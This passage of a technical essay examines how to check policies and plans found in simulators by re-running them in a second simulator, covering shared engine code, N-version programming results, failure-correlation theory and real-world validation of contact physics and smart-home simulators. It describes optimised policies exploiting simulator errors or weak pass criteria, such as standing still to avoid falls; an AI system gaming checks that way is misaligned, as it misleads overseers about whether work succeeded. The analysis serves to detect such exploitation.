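Much of the failure comes from the recordings, which contain 10,000 time steps of walking and no falls, so the networks had no example of a fall to learn from. When Singh gave the networks the true states leading up to falls in MuJoCo, they predicted between 0 and 12% of the falls within a fifth of a second.

The failed policies had also moved far from the recordings. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the trusted policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. This distance is useful because a tester can measure it without a second simulator. It is only a warning, though, because a policy can leave the training data and find a better gait, or stay close to it and fall.

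A separate set of re-runs shows why the pass criterion matters. Singh made compressed copies of the released network, for example by removing some of its weights, and trained two policies in each copy. He then ran the policies in MuJoCo and gave each a walking score, which measures how well the robot follows the commanded speed and direction. The trusted policy scores 0.94 and standing still scores 0.07.

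| Network used for training | Falls in MuJoCo | Walking scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released network | 37% | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| 16-bit weights | 39% | 0.60 and 0.62 |
| 10% of weights removed | 38% | 0.25 and 0.53 |
| 20% of weights removed | 19% | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| 30% of weights removed | 54% | 0.00 and 0.06 |
| 50% of weights removed | 0% | 0.07 and 0.07 |

The policies from the most heavily damaged network in the table stood still, so they never fell and would have passed a re-check that counted only falls. Singh had originally planned to judge the policies by the training reward calculated from MuJoCo's states, but that measure ranked this network and another damaged copy, whose policies also stood still, third and fourth out of nine networks. He added the walking score afterwards.

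Even the best policies in the table fell in nearly a third of episodes or more. Singh trained them for only 500 updates on a laptop, so some of those falls probably happened because the policies were undertrained. The fall rate in the second simulator alone can't distinguish an undertrained policy from an exploiting one. Comparing it with the imagined fall rate helps, because an undertrained policy should fall in both simulators.

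### Fidelity depends on the policy

Singh's three rebuilt networks were accurate on recorded walking and badly wrong about the policies trained in them. A simulator therefore has no single accuracy that applies to every policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* expresses this through the value gap of a policy π:

value gap = |value of π in reality − value of π in the simulator|

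A simulator can have a small gap for one policy and a large one for another, because the policies visit different states. The paper proposes training a simulator to reduce the largest gap any policy can produce. As a practical compromise, it recommends measuring the error in each state and weighting it by how often the policies of interest visit that state. In its experiments, the paper's training method cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

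Another of Singh's tests shows the difference within one simulator. He trained a network on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data. Given recorded commands, it predicted held-out MuJoCo motion more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when the trusted policy chose its own commands, it fell in 39% of imagined episodes inside Singh's network and never fell inside the released one.

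This suggests running a trusted policy in the simulator before a search begins, to check that it behaves as it should. Singh compared this check with prediction error on the released network and the 18 further-trained copies described earlier. Ranking the networks by the trusted policy's performance gave a correlation of about 0.8 with how well policies trained in them walked in MuJoCo. Ranking them by prediction error eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order, and the policies trained in its top three choices all failed. But all 19 networks descend from the same one, so the check may only measure how far each copy had moved from the network in which the trusted policy already worked. The check also requires a trusted policy, which a team with a new robot may not have.

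Evidence from outside robotics is weaker. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied a simulator of a large retailer's stock, in which a policy decides how much of each product to order. They simulated a new ordering policy for products that had really used it and for products that had used the old one. The simulation matched the real records better for the first group. Wang and colleagues point out that some of this difference is unavoidable, because the second group's records come from the old policy. The difference therefore can't show how much the simulator's own accuracy changed.

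The same simulator was also much more accurate for sales than for orders. According to a fitted line, real sales were on average 99% to 100% of simulated sales, while real orders were only about 70% of simulated orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real system modified some orders in ways the simulator left out. A re-check would have found this discrepancy by comparing orders but not by comparing sales.

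The simulator was still useful despite its inaccurate orders. To predict how much stock would arrive under a policy the retailer was about to use, Wang and colleagues trained a forecasting model on the simulator's output for that policy. In the larger of two real deployments, the forecasts had an average error of 9% to 15%, compared with 25% to 28% for a model trained on real records from earlier policies.

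## When simulators share code or assumptions

The re-check works well only if candidates that exploit the first simulator usually fail in the second, which depends on how many errors the two simulators share. Shared errors also make the estimated bug rate too low. Suppose each simulator gives the wrong verdict on 2% of inputs, and both are wrong on 1.5%. They disagree on only 1% of inputs, so the formula for independent errors gives a bug rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

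In that example, the simulators share 75% of their errors. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages. The last column is for the earlier search over 1,000 candidates. It gives the probability that a winner exploits an error even though it passed the re-check, assuming the simulators share score-raising errors as often as other errors.

| Share of errors in common | Disagreement rate | Bug rate from the formula | Passing winners that exploit an error |
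|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 3.9% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 75% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 58% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 64% |

Without a re-check, 63% of winners exploit an error. If the simulators share every error, the re-check slightly raises that percentage among the winners that pass, because it rejects 5% of the sound winners and none of the exploiting ones. The disagreement rate is a poor indicator of how much shared errors weaken the re-check. It falls only from 3.9% to 2.8% between the first row and the third, while the risk that a passing winner exploits an error rises tenfold.

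### What two simulators can have in common

Two simulators can have different names, different developers and different graphics, and still depend on the same code, files or simplifications.

| Shared part | Example of an error both would make | Change that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Engine code | A false contact between a can and a thin basket wall | Use another engine, or another release of the same one |
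| Robot and scene files | A wrong mass or joint limit | Weigh and measure the real part |
| Scoring code and adapters | Accepting a bell press across an air gap | Have someone else write the success check |
| Numerical method | A fast ball that tunnels through a wall | Shorten the time step |
| Physical assumptions | A foot that twists too easily because it touches the ground at a point | Measure the real motion, or use an engine that spreads contact over an area |

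Input files deserve more suspicion than they get, because careful testers deliberately copy them to give both simulators the same masses, sizes and friction. If someone misplaces a decimal point in an object's moment of inertia and copies the figure into three simulators, the object will be ten times too hard to spin in all of them.

Adapters, the code that connects an engine to a benchmark, can also change the physics. Zhou and colleagues found that one release of robosuite, a library that several benchmarks use to run MuJoCo, recalculates the dynamics before each step, which overwrites the contact solver's starting guess. Code in one kitchen benchmark sets the position of a door joint directly between steps. Two benchmarks built on the same library would inherit any fault in its adapter code, even if the engine had no bugs.

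### Which engine runs under which benchmark

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 35 suites of simulated robot tasks and lists the software each one runs on. Of these, 22 run on MuJoCo, 12 on PhysX and one on Genesis. The table shows some of these suites, with ManiSkill added from the paper by Zhou and colleagues.

| Engine | Software on top of it | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
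| MuJoCo | robosuite | LIBERO, RoboCasa |
| MuJoCo | The benchmark's own code | MetaWorld+, HumanoidBench |
| PhysX | SAPIEN | RoboTwin 2.0, ManiSkill |
| PhysX | Isaac Lab | RoboDojo, RoboLab |
| PhysX | OmniGibson | BEHAVIOR-1K |
| Genesis | The benchmark's own code | RoboWits |

Two of the 35 suites picked at random have a 50% chance of running on the same engine. A policy that does well in both LIBERO and RoboCasa has been tested on two sets of tasks but only one contact solver. Moving a policy from SAPIEN to Isaac Lab has the same limitation, because both use PhysX. Moving a can-and-basket task from SAPIEN or Isaac Lab to MuJoCo is a much stronger check, since the can flew out of the basket far more often in PhysX than in MuJoCo in the earlier stress test.

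A test that uses two simulators can still run both on the same engine. In one suite of the RoboEngineer exam, an AI agent tunes a robot controller in one simulator, and the examiners then run it in another with secretly altered dynamics. This is a good test of whether the controller copes with unfamiliar physics. But both simulators run on MuJoCo, so a controller that exploited a fault in MuJoCo's contact code might well keep its advantage in the second.

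The engine's name isn't enough to identify shared code, because releases differ. Two PhysX benchmarks could give different results for the can if only one uses a release with the corrected threshold. The MuJoCo suites in the exam use releases from 3.2 to 3.14.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The obvious remedy is a second simulator whose developers wrote all of its code independently. Software engineers tried this in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program, and a majority vote decides the output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

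*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for every program could have filtered out faults they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

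Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, although under independence we would expect fewer than one such input in a million. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

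About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made them. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and checking whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 inputs on which another failed. The faulty triangle test in PhysX involves similar geometry.

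Programs that contain the same mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result extends to every kind of program. Students wrote the programs, and the longest had only about 1,000 lines. But they pointed out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes. They also suggested that testing may increase the proportion of common faults, because it removes careless slips more easily than widespread misconceptions. If so, mature physics engines could share a larger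 proportion of their remaining bugs than new ones do, although they have fewer bugs in total.

The question has become practical again because a team could now use a language model to write a second or third simulator for little money. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But if one model writes all the simulators, they may share more misconceptions than programs by 27 different people.

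### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs fail together even when their authors never communicate. They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If a tester draws two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs:

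probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

A tester who assumed that failures were independent would predict the squared mean. The variance can't be negative, so the real probability is at least as high. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in use.

Suppose 99% of a simulator's inputs are easy, such as a box sliding across a table, and 0.1% of programs get each one wrong. The other 1% involve many contacts at once, and half of the programs get each of those wrong.

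mean difficulty = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6%
both fail, if independent = 0.006² = 0.0036%
both fail, in fact = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%

Both simulators are wrong on the same input about 70 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, although they share no code. When one is wrong, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is also wrong 42% of the time. A differential tester would find a disagreement rate of 0.70% and calculate a bug rate of 0.35%, but each simulator is wrong on 0.60% of inputs.

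Adding a third simulator and taking a majority vote barely helps in this example. At least two of the three simulators are wrong on half of the hard inputs, so the majority is wrong on 0.50% of all inputs, compared with 0.60% for one simulator. A panel of 101 simulators would do no better. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, the majority of three would be wrong on 65% of the hard inputs, and the majority of a very large panel would be wrong on nearly all of them.

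### Choosing a second simulator with other weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered developers who deliberately use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. Each method then has its own difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

probability that both fail = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

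The covariance can be negative when simulators are weak on different inputs. Suppose simulator A is weak on inputs with many contacts, as before, and simulator B is equally weak on a different 1% of inputs, such as thin objects moving fast. Each is still wrong on 0.6% of inputs, but both are wrong on only 0.0011%. That is less than a third of the rate predicted by assuming independence, and less than 1/200 of the rate for two simulators with the same weak spot.

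This is a reason to pair a hard-contact engine with a soft-contact one, even though the pair will produce more harmless discrepancies. It may also be why no single pair of simulators was best for every driving system in the MultiSim experiments.

In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance calculated from Knight and Leveson's programs was positive. An experiment with planted errors gave a negative one, but Littlewood et al. call that case rather contrived. They still expect two different methods to produce fewer joint failures than the same method used twice, if the programs are equally reliable.

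The last condition matters because a very different simulator can also be a very bad one. In the example above, two simulators of the same kind are wrong together on 0.25% of inputs. If the tester replaced one with a simulator that gave a wrong verdict on a random half of all inputs, the two would be wrong together on 0.30%, so the pair would be worse even though its errors were independent.

### Seismic packages and climate models

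The largest early comparison of scientific programs found many errors that the programs did not share. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts) compared commercial packages for processing seismic data, the recorded echoes geologists use to map underground rock. Over 20 years, different developers had written about 15 such packages in the same programming language, using the same or similar published mathematics. *The T Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports that the packages' results agreed to six significant figures early in the computation but to only one by the end. Hatton rejected other explanations and attributed the disagreement to software faults.

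Comparing separately coded packages was a powerful way to expose coding errors. It would not have revealed a mistake in the published mathematics, because all the packages would have reproduced it. Agreement to one significant figure also does not show that the figure is right.

Research centres often build a new climate model from an old one or borrow parts from each other's models. In 2013, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman grouped climate models by how similar their simulated climates were. Models with common ancestors tended to fall into the same group, so twenty models that agree about future rainfall provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

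In 2003, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf of Sandia National Laboratories objected more generally, calling it improper and dangerous to use agreement between two codes as evidence that either describes reality. They accepted that comparisons can help to find programming errors, but thought that better tests should come first. For a falling ball, a better test would be to compare the simulator with the exact answer. The objection is weaker for a robot that drops a can into a basket, because nobody has an exact answer for that. In both cases, comparing simulators can help to find errors, but agreement does not confirm that either simulator is correct.

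### Two smart-home simulators and a camera

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often two simulators make the same mistake about real devices. It studied smart homes, where an AI agent switches lights and other appliances. The physics is much simpler than that of robot contact, but the researchers could repeat every simulated run in a real home.

The researchers watched the lights with a camera. Before each session, they checked that the camera could distinguish on from off, requiring a brightness difference of at least 10 units and at least 20 times the usual variation. If the check failed, they recorded no verdict instead of counting the trial as agreement. Dusk and bright midday sun both caused some sessions to fail this check.

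The researchers checked four things in each trial: whether the command had completed, whether the software reported the right state after a short delay, whether the camera showed the right effect after the same delay, and whether everything was right once the system had settled. The shortest delay was a twentieth of a second. The simulator SimuHome passed all 240 trials with lights. In the real home, the camera showed the wrong state in 42 of them, although every light eventually reached the right state.

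The researchers then took 160 of these real outcomes, which they call anchors, and ran the same cases in another simulator, S5-HES. Because S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, it could not be used to test the shortest delay. That left 120 cases for the two criteria that involve a delay.

| Criterion | SimuHome passes that failed in the home | S5-HES passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|---|
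| Command completed | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Reported state after the delay | 20 of 160 | 0 of 120 |
| Effect seen by the camera | 30 of 160 | 21 of 120 |
| Settled state | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

The simulators never disagreed on a case that both could judge, so the formula for independent errors would give each a bug rate of zero. Yet the camera showed both making the same mistake in 17.5% of those cases. Requiring a pass from both would have excluded a quarter of all cases and reduced the camera failure rate only from 18.75% to 17.5%. All 20 failures of reported state occurred at the delay S5-HES could not judge, so they would have been excluded without S5-HES detecting any of them.

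Both simulators apparently contain the same simplification. Zhan and colleagues argue that simulations treat success as a fixed state, whereas a real command takes time to pass through software and hardware, and a lamp takes time to dim. Most programmers would leave out these delays even without copying code, since the delays seldom affect the final result.

The failure rates are specific to this home. There were no failures of reported or settled state in 200 trials at two other sites, but devices there reported a change only after confirming it, and the cameras were too slow to check the shortest delays. The simulator comparison covers only one type of task, so it doesn't show that other pairs of simulators share as many errors.

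### Tossing a real cube

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) provides the most direct evidence for contact physics. It uses Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet to simulate each of 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The engines calculate contact differently. Drake treats touching surfaces as springs with damping, MuJoCo uses its own softened version of rigid contact, and Bullet treats the bodies as rigid but may stop its calculation before reaching an exact solution.

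The researchers tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately in each engine to match the recordings as closely as possible. The average errors after tuning were:

| Engine | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The tuned friction values differ from the 0.18 measured with a tilting table, so they partly make up for other faults in the engines. The rotation errors had a standard deviation of about 20 degrees in each engine. In Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube occasionally slid where the real one bounced, and settled on a different face.

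All three engines did badly on several of the same tosses. These tosses often involved an edge or corner hitting the table with friction, but Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated them from the rest. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that some inputs will be hard for every engine, which would explain the overlap. Errors in the recordings could also explain it, because they would make all three simulations look wrong on the same toss.

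A majority vote among Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo would have given the wrong answer about bouncing. Drake and Bullet had similar errors, and both produced less bounce than the real cube. MuJoCo produced more bounce than the other two, though it was the least accurate engine overall.

Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines predicted the vertical motion well, but when the robot landed on the rear parts of its feet, both overestimated how severely it twisted. The researchers suggest this happened because both simulations used contact at single points, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting. A gait that depended on the robot twisting so easily could pass in both engines and fail on the robot.

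### Measuring how many errors two simulators share

The easiest first step is a lineage audit, in which the tester goes through the levels in the table above and records where each simulator's engine, files, adapters and scoring code came from, including release numbers. This exposes shared origins like those of SAPIEN and Isaac Lab. The tester also has to list the physical assumptions, because an audit of code alone would have missed the ones Drake and MuJoCo share.

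Planted bugs show which levels a comparison covers. The tester can put a wrong mass in a robot file, a faulty friction rule in one engine and a lenient threshold in a success check, then see which cause a discrepancy. If the wrong mass causes none, both simulators probably read the same file. A bug planted in one engine tests whether the comparison is sensitive enough to detect an error that the other engine doesn't have. Neither test measures what share of natural errors the simulators have in common, because the tester chooses where to plant the bugs.

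Recorded bugs are more realistic. The tester collects runs in which the original simulator is known to be wrong and counts how many go equally wrong in the other one. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on their 20 recorded false contacts, and none reappeared with the corrected threshold. With only 20 cases, the true share that would reappear could still be as high as 14%. The test also covers only that one bug, so the result doesn't apply to contact errors in general.

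Finding errors that come from a shared physical assumption requires physical trials, and choosing those trials at random is inefficient. In the worked example of difficulty, both simulators are wrong on 0.25% of inputs, so a tester who checked 300 random inputs would have a 47% chance of finding no joint error. But on the hard inputs both are wrong a quarter of the time, so 20 trials there would reveal about five joint errors.

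Disagreements can help the tester find the hard inputs. In the same example, 72% of disagreements fall on the hard 1% of inputs. The tester should therefore run physical trials on inputs where the simulators agree but that are close to ones where they disagree. This doesn't work for an effect that both simulators leave out everywhere, such as the lamp's delay. To catch that kind of omission, the tester has to use the list of assumptions and choose trials in which each one is likely to matter, such as landing on the back of a foot.

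A modest number of trials can also predict where a simulator will be wrong next. Zhan and colleagues grouped their real trials by the criterion, the kind of action and the path the command took. For a group in which k of n simulator passes had failed in the home, they estimated the risk as

risk = (k + ½) / (n + 1)

With 30 failures in 160 passes, this gives 19%. They fixed the estimates in advance and tested them on a new set-up, in which opening or closing a door switched a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software with virtual devices, not from a simulator. In all eleven sessions, the estimates predicted failures better than a baseline that ignored the criterion and the kind of action. But in seven of the eight sessions in the larger group, a simple table of each device's past delays did better still. Both the estimates and the table got their useful information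 from measurements of the home.

A team can't practically run enough trials to prove that its simulators share almost no errors. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. If two simulators are each wrong on 1 input in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 in 100 million, which would take about 460 million physical trials to confirm. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. A team can test whether simulators share many errors, but it should not estimate how often both are wrong by multiplying two small bug rates.

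### The value of partial independence

A second simulator can be worth having even if it shares many errors with the original. In the table at the start of this section, when the two simulators share 30% of errors, a winner that passes has a 35% chance of exploiting one. The chance is 63% without a second simulator and 1.8% with the nearly independent re-check calculated earlier. In the earlier example, where a sound winner is worth about 82 points and an exploiting one about 50, adding the simulator that shares 30% of errors raises the average value of an accepted winner from 62 to 71.

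Knight and Leveson found a similar benefit when they combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority result. The average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, even though the programs shared some faults. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also cite an experiment with two programs, in which a backup prevented about 70% of the failures that the main program would have caused alone.

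Running two copies of the same program can still help, because a bug may affect only one of them if their inputs or internal states differ. Pairs of Tandem fault-tolerant computers running the same software survived 82% of the recorded failures caused by that software, because the conditions that triggered a fault seldom arose on both machines at once. Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made the interceptor programs fail. The programs failed again in 0% to 99% of cases, depending on the fault.

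Someone with only one engine can test a winning plan by rerunning it from a slightly different starting position. A shift of a few centimetres may make a plan fail if it depends on a ball tunnelling through a wall, but a plan that depends on a wrong mass or a missing delay will pass every time.
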